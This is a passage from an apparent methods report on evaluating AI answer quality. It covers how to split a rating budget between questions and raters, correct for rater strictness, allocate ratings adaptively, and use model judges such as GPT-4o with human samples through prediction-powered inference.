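An employer could test fairly cheaply whether extra time or subject training reduces rating errors. To test time, it could mix answers with known labels into the ordinary work, randomly assign raters a short or long time limit, and compare their accuracy on those answers. To test training, it could make the same comparison after giving some medical answers to raters with medical training and others to raters without it. If the extra time or training removed few errors, the money would be better spent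 on more questions.

### More questions or more raters?

Suppose researchers can afford 600 ratings of one system. They could collect one rating for each of 600 answers, or ratings from three people for each of 200 answers. The better choice depends on why ratings vary.

Ratings vary partly because some questions have answers that nearly all raters would accept, and others have answers that nearly all would reject. The question variance, σ_q², measures how much the share of raters who would accept an answer varies from one question to another. The rater variance, σ_r², measures how much individual ratings of the same answer vary around that share, averaged over questions.

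Averaging K independent ratings of an answer divides the rater variance by K, so the average rating for one question has a variance of σ_q² + σ_r²/K. Averaging over N independent questions divides all of this by N:

variance of the score = σ_q²/N + σ_r²/(NK)

NK is the total number of ratings. If the budget fixes it at 600, the second term stays the same however the researchers divide the ratings, while the first gets smaller with every added question. One rating per question therefore gives the most precise average. With a question variance of 0.10 and a rater variance of 0.06, the options are:

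| Questions | Raters per question | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 3 | 2.4 points |
| 120 | 5 | 3.1 points |

With three raters per question, matching the precision of 600 questions rated once each would take 450 questions and 1,350 ratings, or 2.25 times the budget.

The two variances in the example add up to 0.16, which is the variance of a yes-or-no rating when 80% of the ratings are "yes". Researchers can estimate how much of this comes from differences between raters by having two people rate the same answers in a pilot. If a share p of raters would accept an answer, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single rating of that answer. The rater variance is therefore half the rate of disagreement, so a rater variance of 0.06 means that two raters disagree on 12% of answers.

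Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found that on a fixed budget, rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings of machine translation systems than rating n/2 documents twice each. Their data covered 181 documents in each of two language pairs, with 13 to 15 systems per pair, and three professional translators had marked the errors in every translation. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether each study's significant differences between systems had the same direction in another study of the same design.

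Disagreement about single items can largely cancel out over many items. For the English–Chinese translations, two translators' rankings of the systems on a single document correlated at 0.29 on average (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings). Over all the documents both had rated, the correlation was 0.85. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not hold where raters vary more or items vary less. Judging whether a quote supports an answer could be such a task, so a pilot is worth doing before copying their design.

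### A strict rater stays strict

The formula assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent. But a rater who is stricter than average tends to be strict on every item, and adding questions doesn't average out that strictness.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) show how much a reviewer's strictness can affect scores, using ratings of 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI system. Two reviewers who scored recordings from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined partway through, the raw scores levelled off, although the system was improving. Adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, the scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over about five months. Scoring interviews is a different task from checking evidence, and two reviewers are too few to show how much raters usually differ.

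If R people share the work equally, differences in their strictness add roughly σ_s²/R to the variance of the score, where σ_s² is the variance in strictness between raters. Suppose raters' acceptance rates typically differ from the average by five percentage points. If three people do all 600 single ratings, the standard error rises from 1.6 points to about 3.3, but if 25 people do them, it rises only to about 1.9. The number of raters per question and the number in the whole project are therefore separate decisions, and a project with one rating per question can still spread the work over 25 people.

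When the aim is to compare systems, the cheapest way to keep differences in raters' strictness from skewing the results is to have the same person judge every system's answer to a given question. A strict rater then lowers all the systems' scores together. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend this because it also cancels out a rater's quirks that appear only on certain questions, such as a dislike of a particular style in legal documents. They also advise giving every rater an equal share of the work, so that a few fast raters don't decide the result.

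### When several ratings are worth the money

When researchers have no more questions to add, collecting more ratings per question may be the only way to improve precision. With 115 questions and the variances in the example, the standard error is 3.7 points with one rating per question and 3.2 with three. Tripling the rating cost for half a point is poor value. Even an unlimited number of raters would leave the standard error at 2.9, because the sample of questions would still be small.

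*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows the same order of priorities in an evaluation with no human raters. It divides a budget of language model calls among questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, prompt wordings, and repeated calls. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. After a 30-question pilot, the method therefore used the budget on the remaining 170 questions first and tried other prompt wordings only after using all the questions.

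New questions can also be expensive. Suppose each question costs c_q dollars to write, answer and prepare for rating, and each rating costs c_r. A budget B pays for N = B/(c_q + Kc_r) questions. Putting this into the variance formula and choosing K to make the result as small as possible gives

K = √[(c_q/c_r) × (σ_r²/σ_q²)]

With the variances in the example, three raters per question are best when a question costs 15 times as much as a rating, or $22.50 at $1.50 a rating. The questions in GopherCite's test were free because they came from public datasets, but a research question for which an expert has spent hours writing criteria costs well over that.

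Measuring agreement also requires more than one rating, though not for every question. With 600 ratings, researchers could have one person rate each of 450 answers and three people rate each of another 50. If they averaged the ratings for each question before averaging over all 500 questions, the standard error would be about 1.8 points instead of 1.6. That small increase is worth accepting for an estimate of how often raters disagree. Researchers should choose the 50 questions at random, because raters usually agree more on easy answers.

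The strongest reason for several raters is that a vote can remove errors that would otherwise make the score wrong on average. The variance formula leaves out such errors. Take the earlier example of a system with 80% good answers, whose raters independently pass 85% of good answers and 30% of bad ones:

| Use of 600 ratings | Expected score | Average error in one direction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
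| 600 answers, one rating each | 74.0% | 6.0 points too low | 1.8 points |
| 200 answers, majority of three | 79.5% | 0.5 points too low | 2.9 points |

Three raters per answer are clearly better here for estimating the true rate, because a single rating per answer gives a more precise but biased estimate. Correcting single ratings for known error rates is an alternative, but measuring those rates also costs money. Voting would help less if raters tended to make the same mistakes.

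One rating per answer is still better for detecting a difference between two systems. Suppose the second system has 70% good answers. With 600 ratings per system, single ratings shrink the true gap of 10 points to 5.5, which is 2.1 standard errors if the systems answer separate questions. Taking the majority of three ratings preserves more of the gap, 7.2 points, but covers only 200 answers per system, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors. This fits the results on translation, where the aim was to rank systems. A researcher who needs a trustworthy percentage may have to divide the same budget differently from one who only needs to know which system is better.

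Extra raters can also help find evidence. When Niwa and colleagues combined their three checkers' labels, "supported" or "refuted" took priority over "not enough information", because checkers had to point to a passage to use either label. If each checker has a 70% chance of finding the decisive passage, and their chances are independent, at least one of the three finds it 97% of the time, while at least two find it only 78% of the time. But the rule also means that one checker's mistake can decide the label. If each checker misreads an irrelevant passage as decisive 5% of the time, at least one does so for 14% of claims. The rule works best if somebody rereads any passage that only one checker considered decisive.

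### When disagreement is part of the answer

Pandita, Korn and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*, first released in 2025. In their simulations, based on five datasets of human labels, spending a fixed budget on more raters per item made comparisons between models more reliable than spending it on more items. About 1,000 ratings in total, with more than ten per item, were often enough for a reliable comparison.

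The difference comes mainly from what they wanted to measure. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of two comments that most raters call toxic, one by a narrow margin and the other by a wide one. A majority vote gives both the same label. If a model should predict how people divide, researchers need to know whether 60% or 90% of them object. One rating can't show this for a given comment. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from ten ratings has a standard error of 15 points, and an estimate from 100 ratings has a standard error of 5.

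*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, May 2026) examined a weakness of the earlier simulations, which treated the ratings of different items as unrelated even though most people rate many items and bring the same habits to each. It used three datasets that record who gave each rating. In DICES, people judged chatbot conversations for safety. In D3code, they judged texts for offensiveness, and in the third dataset, they judged social media comments for toxicity.

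The researchers repeatedly drew items and raters from these datasets and simulated two models. Model A's labels followed the human ratings, and model B's were the same labels with some changed at random. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test detected that A was better. They did this both with new raters drawn for every item and with each rater's habits preserved across items.

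The table gives the results when 30% of B's labels were changed. "Majority label" means the models were compared by how often each matched the most common human label, and "share of raters" means they were compared by how closely each matched the proportions of people choosing each label.

| Dataset and measure | Habits ignored: total ratings (raters per item) | Habits included: total ratings (raters per item) |
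|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority label | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES, share of raters | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity, majority label | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, share of raters | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

In these comparisons, including raters' habits usually raised either the total number of ratings needed or the best number of raters per item, and it never lowered the requirements. The increases are approximate because the researchers tried only a few widely spaced budgets, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. Pandita and colleagues advise people who build evaluation datasets to consider collecting more ratings per item. Yet for the majority label on toxic comments, one rating per item remained the best division of the budget, even when the total had to be five times as large.

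These data all concern subjective judgments about safety, toxicity and offence, on which people can differ without anyone being wrong. Whether a quote names the river in a question usually has a definite answer, so a split among raters more often means that somebody missed something. The recommendation of 40 or 100 raters per item therefore doesn't carry over to GopherCite's kind of test. The finding about raters' habits does carry over, since people who check evidence can also be consistently strict or lenient. Researchers should record an anonymous identifier for each rater, which costs almost nothing and lets them measure this effect.

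### Spending more on the closest contests

Most evaluations give every system the same number of ratings, including systems that are obviously much worse than the others. GopherCite's raters judged the random-sentence control on all 115 questions, although far fewer questions would have shown that GopherCite was better. The extra ratings would have been more useful for comparing systems with similar scores.

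Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues choose which system to rate next while the evaluation is running (*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, August 2026). One of their methods starts with ratings of five items per system and ranks the systems by average score. It then picks the next system at random, with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, so the leader is twice as likely to be picked as the second-place system and three times as likely as the third. The method updates the ranking after each rating.

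With five systems and 1,500 ratings, equal allocation gives each system 300. If the ranking stayed the same throughout, the rank-based method would give them about 657, 328, 219, 164 and 131, from best to worst. Assuming independent ratings with a variance of 0.16 each, the standard error of the gap between the top two would fall from 3.3 points to 2.7, while that for the bottom two would rise from 3.3 to 4.7. The rank-based method is therefore useful only to someone who cares mainly about the best systems.

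Assigning ratings by rank alone can still waste effort. If the leader is 20 points ahead, rating it again adds little information, while third and fourth place may be almost tied. A second method therefore uses both the gap between each pair of systems and the uncertainty in that gap. It selects the system for which one more rating should do most to settle the order, giving extra weight to places near the top. It can also handle a system added late, since having few ratings makes that system's position very uncertain.

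The researchers tested their methods on about 290,000 existing human ratings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, covering 37 contests with an average of 15 systems each. They measured how well each method reproduced the full ranking, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and mistakes near the top of the ranking count most. Equal allocation scored an average of 0.924 across different budgets, compared with 0.951 for the rank-based method and 0.950 for the pairwise method. An idealized method with advance access to all the ratings scored 0.951, leaving little room for improvement. The organizers of the 2026 competition used this kind of allocation in their live human evaluation.

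The items have to be rated in random order. If easy items come first, a system that gets few ratings will be rated only on easy ones, and its average will be too high. In the simulations, this ordering reduced the rank-based method's score to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal allocation. Zouhar and colleagues correct for it by estimating each item's difficulty along with each system's quality, and predicting the missing ratings. With that correction, the rank-based method scored 0.903.

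In a live evaluation, raters also see better and better answers as weak systems drop out, and they may become stricter without noticing. Existing ratings can't reproduce this effect, but repeating a few early items later in the project would show whether it was happening. A system that does badly on its first few items by chance can also get few further ratings and keep a score that is too low. Researchers who want to publish a supported-and-plausible rate for every system should first give every system the same random set of questions, and use adaptive allocation only for the remaining ratings.

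## Can AI models assist or replace paid raters?

A model judge can rate every answer on a benchmark for far less than human raters charge, which removes many of the trade-offs in the cost model. In several published comparisons, recent judges ranked systems in much the same order as people did. Judges are less reliable for estimating a supported-and-plausible rate, because a judge that is more lenient than people raises every system's score. Researchers therefore still need human ratings to measure the judge's error, but often need fewer of them.

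### People and GPT-4o at TREC

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* compares people with GPT-4o on a task similar to the one GopherCite's raters had. Forty-five systems wrote answers on 36 topics from recent Bing searches, citing web passages. A person and GPT-4o each judged whether the cited passage gave full, partial or no support for each sentence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the human judges.

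A system could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the organizers couldn't afford to have people read them all. They checked only the first citation in each sentence so that they could cover more topics. A sentence therefore got no credit if only its second citation contained the evidence. That makes the scores a rough measure of the systems, but the comparison between judges is still fair because both read the same passage.

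People made 10,907 judgments in all. For 22 topics they chose labels without seeing GPT-4o's, and for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label first. In the last column of the table, full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5.

| Who labelled | Judgments | Full | Partial | None | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from scratch | 6,742 | 41% | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, same sentences | 6,742 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 64% |
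| People who saw GPT-4o's label | 4,165 | 44% | 26% | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, same sentences | 4,165 | 49% | 32% | 19% | 65% |

People working from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient than people. It found no support about half as often, and its labels would have raised the average score by 11 points.

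People who saw GPT-4o's label first matched it 72% of the time, and kappa rose to about 0.57. Seeing the label may have prompted some of them to reread the passage and notice a detail they had missed, but they may also have accepted the label whenever they were unsure. The share of cases in which GPT-4o chose "full" and the person chose "none" hardly changed (5.9% when people judged from scratch, 6.3% when they saw the label). The extra agreement therefore came from smaller differences, where it is easiest to go along with a suggestion. The two groups of judgments also covered different topics, which could explain part of the increase.

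The 72% therefore shouldn't count as evidence that GPT-4o is accurate. Researchers could measure the model's influence on raters by showing some of them a deliberately wrong label and counting how many adopt it.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

The researchers had another person re-examine 537 of the disagreements, about 15 per topic, from scratch. When the original person had labelled the sentence without help, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original person 31% of the time, and chose the third label in the remaining 18%. The results were similar when the original person had seen GPT-4o's label (52% and 37%).

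This suggests that GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than the people hired to check the same passages. If the independent judge was always right, and GPT-4o and the original raters were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and people working from scratch about 70%. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o and the raters may sometimes have agreed on a wrong label. The independent judge was also only one person, and was more lenient than either GPT-4o or the raters, labelling half of the disputed sentences "full support".

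The researchers also gave the disputed sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the original human raters. For the sentences labelled from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the human raters. This is weaker evidence in GPT-4o's favour than the human re-check, because language models tend to make similar mistakes. Both models labelled about half of the disputed sentences "partial support".

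People's mistakes mostly came from careless reading. One person found no support for a statement that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. People also sometimes marked a sentence fully supported when the passage contained no evidence for it, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence. It also tended to rate a sentence partially supported when the sentence only shared a theme with the passage.

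Despite these differences, people and GPT-4o ranked the 45 systems similarly. The correlation between their rankings (Kendall's tau) was above 0.79, which means they disagreed about which system was better in roughly one in ten of the 990 pairs. Many mistakes on single sentences cancel out in a system's average, and GPT-4o's leniency raised all the systems' scores together.

### Newer judges

TREC repeated the comparison a year later with harder questions of two or three sentences each. NIST's assessors and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, checked the first citation in each answer sentence on 22 topics (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026). The assessors' and the model's rankings of systems again correlated highly, but scores on single topics varied more. The report concludes that the model is a reliable substitute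 for people for ranking systems.

Another part of the same evaluation shows why a good ranking isn't enough for estimating a rate. NIST's assessors edited lists of essential facts for each topic, and then either they or GPT-4.1 decided which of them each answer fully covered. All 20 systems that people assessed scored higher when GPT-4.1 decided. Their average rose from about 25% to 34%, although the answers and the lists were the same.

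How well automated rankings match human ones also depends on the task. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) tested an automated judge on systems that help readers decide whether to trust a news story. The judge's ranking correlated with the official human ranking at 0.68 for one set of 33 entries and 0.87 for another set of 26.

A more capable AI judge doesn't necessarily agree with people on individual answers, even when their average scores are close. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that explains policies to students, had both people and GPT-5.4 score the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. On whether the answers stuck to the documents, people averaged 1.63 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67, but weighted kappa was only 0.40. On correctness, GPT-5.4 was more generous (1.44 against 1.24) and kappa was 0.14.

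TREC now has a competition for automated judges. According to TREC Auto-Judge (2025), entrants in 2026 receive the answers that systems submitted to two other TREC competitions and must predict each system's score. The organizers will compare the predictions with manual assessments, which they planned to release after that year's conference.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Researchers can also have the model rate the answers for which its confidence is high and send the rest to people. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Careful raters had already labelled every sentence accurate or inaccurate. The task was to judge whether each sentence was true rather than whether a source supported it, so people recruited through Prolific could search the web.

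The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. If 30 of the 50 runs gave the verdict "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
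| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This was a net gain of about 30 correct ratings, which raised accuracy on the full set by 1.6 percentage points. The AI's ratings were used for the remaining sentences, and about 92% of those were right.

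Dividing the work this way helps only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident, and people do better than the AI when its confidence is low. Both were true here. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the improvement might be slightly smaller on new ones. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

The method would also be much cheaper than having people rate every sentence, since they rated only 15% of them. But nobody checked the other 85%, and the AI got about one in twelve of those wrong. If most of those errors were false sentences that it accepted, a benchmark score based on its labels would be too high. Having people also rate a random sample of the confident cases would show how often the AI accepts false sentences.

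### Evidence helps, but verdicts mislead

In a second round of experiments, Jain and colleagues tested which parts of the AI's work to show people. They divided participants into ten groups. One got no help, and the others saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. One group saw two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't.

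Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. People who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

People who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so a loss of 23 points on those would cancel a gain of 15 points on the rest. Overall, this group wasn't significantly more accurate than people with no help.

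A verdict lets the rater finish without weighing the evidence, and the rater can't easily tell which verdicts are wrong. People who saw only a verdict and a confidence score still relied on the AI too much, even though the score was low for all these sentences and fairly well calibrated. Quotations leave the decision to the rater, and they can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

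The two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt. Search results without the selected quotations had no clear effect either, perhaps because people ignored them or would have found the same pages themselves.

Researchers can also limit deference by asking people to decide before they see any advice, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did. Jain and colleagues note that this has worked in earlier research.

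### Why the help stopped working

Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. Showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

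The likely explanation is that experienced raters had become better at finding and weighing evidence themselves, so they learned little from the AI's quotations, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

People may have improved partly because they spent more time on each sentence, not only because of practice. They completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first round but an average of 13 in the third, so each rating took almost twice as long. If they were paid by the hour, each would also have cost almost twice as much. Anyone who wants similar accuracy may need to budget for slower work as well as training.

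The improvement also makes it harder to tell how much the quotations contributed to the 91.3%. The raters who saw quotations worked later than those whose unaided votes gave 89.3%, and some had taken part in earlier experiments. In the third round, combining the AI with unaided people gave 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence, so experience and slower work could explain about half of the two-point difference. The ten-group experiment is better evidence that quotations help inexperienced raters, because all ten groups worked during the same period.

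Any fixed division of work between people and AI will need repeated testing, because both human and AI raters improve. People might outperform a stronger AI on fewer sentences, or the cases where it has low confidence might be just as hard for people.

### Correcting a model's average

*Prediction-powered inference* lets researchers use a model's ratings without assuming they are right. The model rates many answers, people rate a small random sample, and the researchers use the sample to correct the model's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They proved that it gives valid confidence intervals whatever model supplies the predictions, and demonstrated it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology.

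For a supported-and-plausible rate, the calculation is

estimate = model's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − model's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose a model judge passes 86% of 3,000 answers. People rate another 115 answers and pass 92 of them (80.0%), while the model passes 99 of the same 115 (86.1%). The model's pass rate was 6.1 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 86.0 − 6.1, or 79.9%.

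The estimate is more precise than the human ratings alone if the model usually agrees with people. Its variance is

variance of the model's ratings / N + variance of (human rating − model rating) / n

where N is the number of answers that only the model rates and n is the number that people rate too. With a pass rate of 80%, a single human rating has a variance of 0.16. Now suppose the model disagrees with people on 8% of answers and is too strict as often as it is too lenient. The difference between the two ratings is then 0 for 92% of answers, 1 for 4% and −1 for 4%. Its average is 0 and its variance is 0.08, half that of a human rating.

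With 115 human ratings and 3,000 model ratings, the variance is 0.16/3,000 + 0.08/115, or 0.00075. Getting the same precision from people alone would take about 214 human ratings (0.16/0.00075). For a test the size of GopherCite's, the 90% margin of error would fall from 6.1 points to 4.5.

More model ratings would add little. Even with an unlimited number, the 115 human ratings would be only as informative as 230 human ratings alone, because the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring the model's errors on a small sample.

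If the model often disagrees with people, the correction can add more noise than the model's ratings remove. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's ratings a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The table shows how many human ratings each version is worth with the same 115 human and 3,000 model ratings. It assumes balanced disagreement, a true rate of 80% and the best possible weight.

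| Model disagrees with people on | Original method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of answers | 399 | 438 |
| 8% of answers | 214 | 251 |
| 12% of answers | 146 | 184 |
| 20% of answers | 89 | 133 |

In the last row, the original method is worse than ignoring the model. *The RAT* (2026) tested a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which recognized most successes but also passed many failures. The paper similarly concludes that a poorly calibrated judge can add ratings without meaningfully reducing uncertainty.

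The sample that people rate has to be random. If raters skip difficult answers, as GopherCite's may have done, the correction reflects the model's errors on the easier ones. The correction also only brings the model's ratings closer to those people would have given. If people would accept GopherCite's answer about Red Bull, the corrected score will also count it as acceptable.

### Comparing two systems

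The same method works for comparing two systems. The model scores both systems' answers to many questions, and people score both systems' answers to a random few of those questions. Researchers then use the human scores to correct the model's estimate of the gap between the systems.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on six sets of machine translation ratings in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They showed that when automatic scores far outnumber human ones, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation, across questions, between the gap in the systems' human scores and the gap in their automatic scores. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36% of the human ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 only about 9%.

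A judge can therefore rank systems almost perfectly and still save little human work. If its scores show that system A is better on average but not on which questions, the correlation between the gaps will be low. A judge whose scores consistently move in the wrong direction can still be useful, because the human sample shows the pattern and the judge's scores then get a negative weight.

The researchers also developed a test for small samples that doesn't assume the estimate follows a bell curve. It assumes instead that the differences between systems are spread symmetrically around their average.

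### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no better than the system it judges can at most halve the number of human ratings needed, however many ratings it supplies.

If ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the correct ones, the best possible correction makes each human rating worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

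ratings. Let b be the share of the system's answers that are good, and a the share on which the judge gives the correct label. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a is at least 50% but no higher than b, then ρ² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed 2.

When an AI judge makes mistakes at least as often as the system it is rating, researchers need a sample of human ratings to measure the judge's errors. If the system fails on 5% of questions and the judge is wrong on 5% of answers, measuring the judge's errors precisely is about as hard as measuring the system's failures directly.

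The limit is a best case, and the actual saving can be far smaller. The judge in the earlier example disagrees with people on 8% of answers. For a system with a true rate of 80%, the weighted method makes 115 human ratings worth 251. For a system with a true rate of 95% and the same balanced 8% disagreement, they are worth only 118. Judges therefore have to improve along with the systems they evaluate to remain as useful.

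If people pass most answers, an AI judge that passes every answer will usually agree with them, but it won't reduce the number of human ratings needed. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge agrees with people on 92% of each system's answers, its scores could be 8 points too high for one system and 8 points too low for another, which could reverse the order of systems up to 16 points apart.

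Dorner and colleagues checked their result on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. The best possible multiplier stayed below 2 in nearly every case. The exceptions on MMLU came when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, but the multiplier stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

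### Does the limit apply to current judges?

The proof is mathematical, so it still holds for newer models if its conditions are met, but they may not be. It assumes yes-or-no labels, a random human sample, an unbiased estimate and a judge that is wrong at least as often as the system. The last condition is the most likely to fail for support ratings, because checking whether a quote proves an answer is usually easier than finding the answer and the quote. Dorner and colleagues make the same exception for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, their maximum rises from 2 to 4.

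GPT-4o would have saved few human ratings at TREC 2024. If only "full support" counts as a pass, people working from scratch passed 41% of the sentences, and GPT-4o agreed with them on about 74%. The limit of 2 doesn't apply, because the agreement rate is well above the pass rate. But the correlation between their ratings was only about 0.47, so adding GPT-4o's ratings would have made each human rating worth at most 1.3 human ratings alone. That would have reduced the number of human ratings needed by about 22% at most.

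This calculation treats the human labels as correct, but the re-check suggests that many weren't. More careful human ratings might agree better with GPT-4o, in which case using its ratings would save more. Improving the human sample could therefore be a better use of money than enlarging it.

The AI rater in Jain and colleagues' study was correct about 88% of the time. If it kept that accuracy, the limit would apply to any system with at least 88% of its sentences accurate. A more accurate rater would raise that threshold, but researchers most want to test the newest systems, and there may be no clearly better rater for them.

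Sending only the uncertain cases to people meant that they had to rate 85% fewer sentences. But this method leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected, so it doesn't break the limit, which applies only to unbiased estimates. Researchers can correct those mistakes too by taking random human samples from both the confident and the uncertain cases, correcting each group separately and weighting the groups by size. This may do somewhat better than one random sample, but when Dorner and colleagues tried a similar approach with judges weaker than the system they judged, the multiplier still rarely exceeded 2.

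The limit also applies to human raters. If crowdworkers rate thousands of answers and experts rate a few, the expert ratings can be used to correct for the crowdworkers' errors. But when the crowdworkers' majority vote is wrong more often than the system being evaluated, their ratings can at most double the value of the expert ratings.

### Which answers should people check?

Before relying on a judge, researchers need to know how closely its ratings follow people's. A small random sample can give a misleading answer if it happens to contain unusually easy or difficult cases. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to find a more representative sample:

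1. The judge and several other models score every answer.
2. A program calculates how well the judge's scores agree with the other models' scores on the full set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the researchers can afford, and repeats the calculation on each.
4. People rate the subset on which this agreement is closest to the figure for the full set.

Suppose the judge's scores correlate with the other models' at 0.70 on the full set, and at 0.52, 0.69 and 0.83 on three of the subsets. The method would choose the subset with 0.69, because it is closest to the full-set correlation. This assumes that a subset that is typical of how well models agree with each other is also typical of how well the judge agrees with people.

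The researchers tested this on 15 sets of human ratings from four datasets, which included summaries, stories and medical texts. They used each of five models as the judge, which made 75 combinations. With samples of 5 to 50 answers, the method's estimates of the judge's reliability were on average 18.7% closer to the true figure than those from random samples. The method needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy.

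These averages overstate how dependable the method is for someone who will use it only once. When the researchers averaged the errors over 40 trials, it beat random selection in 84% of comparisons. In single trials, it did so only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 answers its advantage almost disappeared. It probably helps mainly by avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative sample.

The amount the method saves depends on who does the rating. In the paper's example, replacing 50 ratings with 25 would save $1,041.67, given a medical expert who earns $500 an hour and spends five minutes on each rating. At the $20 an hour and three minutes per rating in the earlier cost example, skipping 25 ratings would save $25 in pay.

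Most of the tests measured agreement or correlation on graded scales, not on yes-or-no ratings of evidence. Unell and colleagues warn against confusing this kind of reliability with accuracy. A judge that scores every answer one point too high can still have a perfect rank correlation with human scores.

The method also works badly when the models agree with one another for reasons people don't share, as GPT-4o and Llama did on many of the disputed TREC sentences. It is most useful when expert ratings are expensive, the budget covers only a few dozen answers, and researchers need to decide whether a judge is worth using. To correct the judge's supported-and-plausible rate afterwards, researchers should have people rate a separate random sample, because the subset the method selects represents agreement between models and may not represent the judge's average error.
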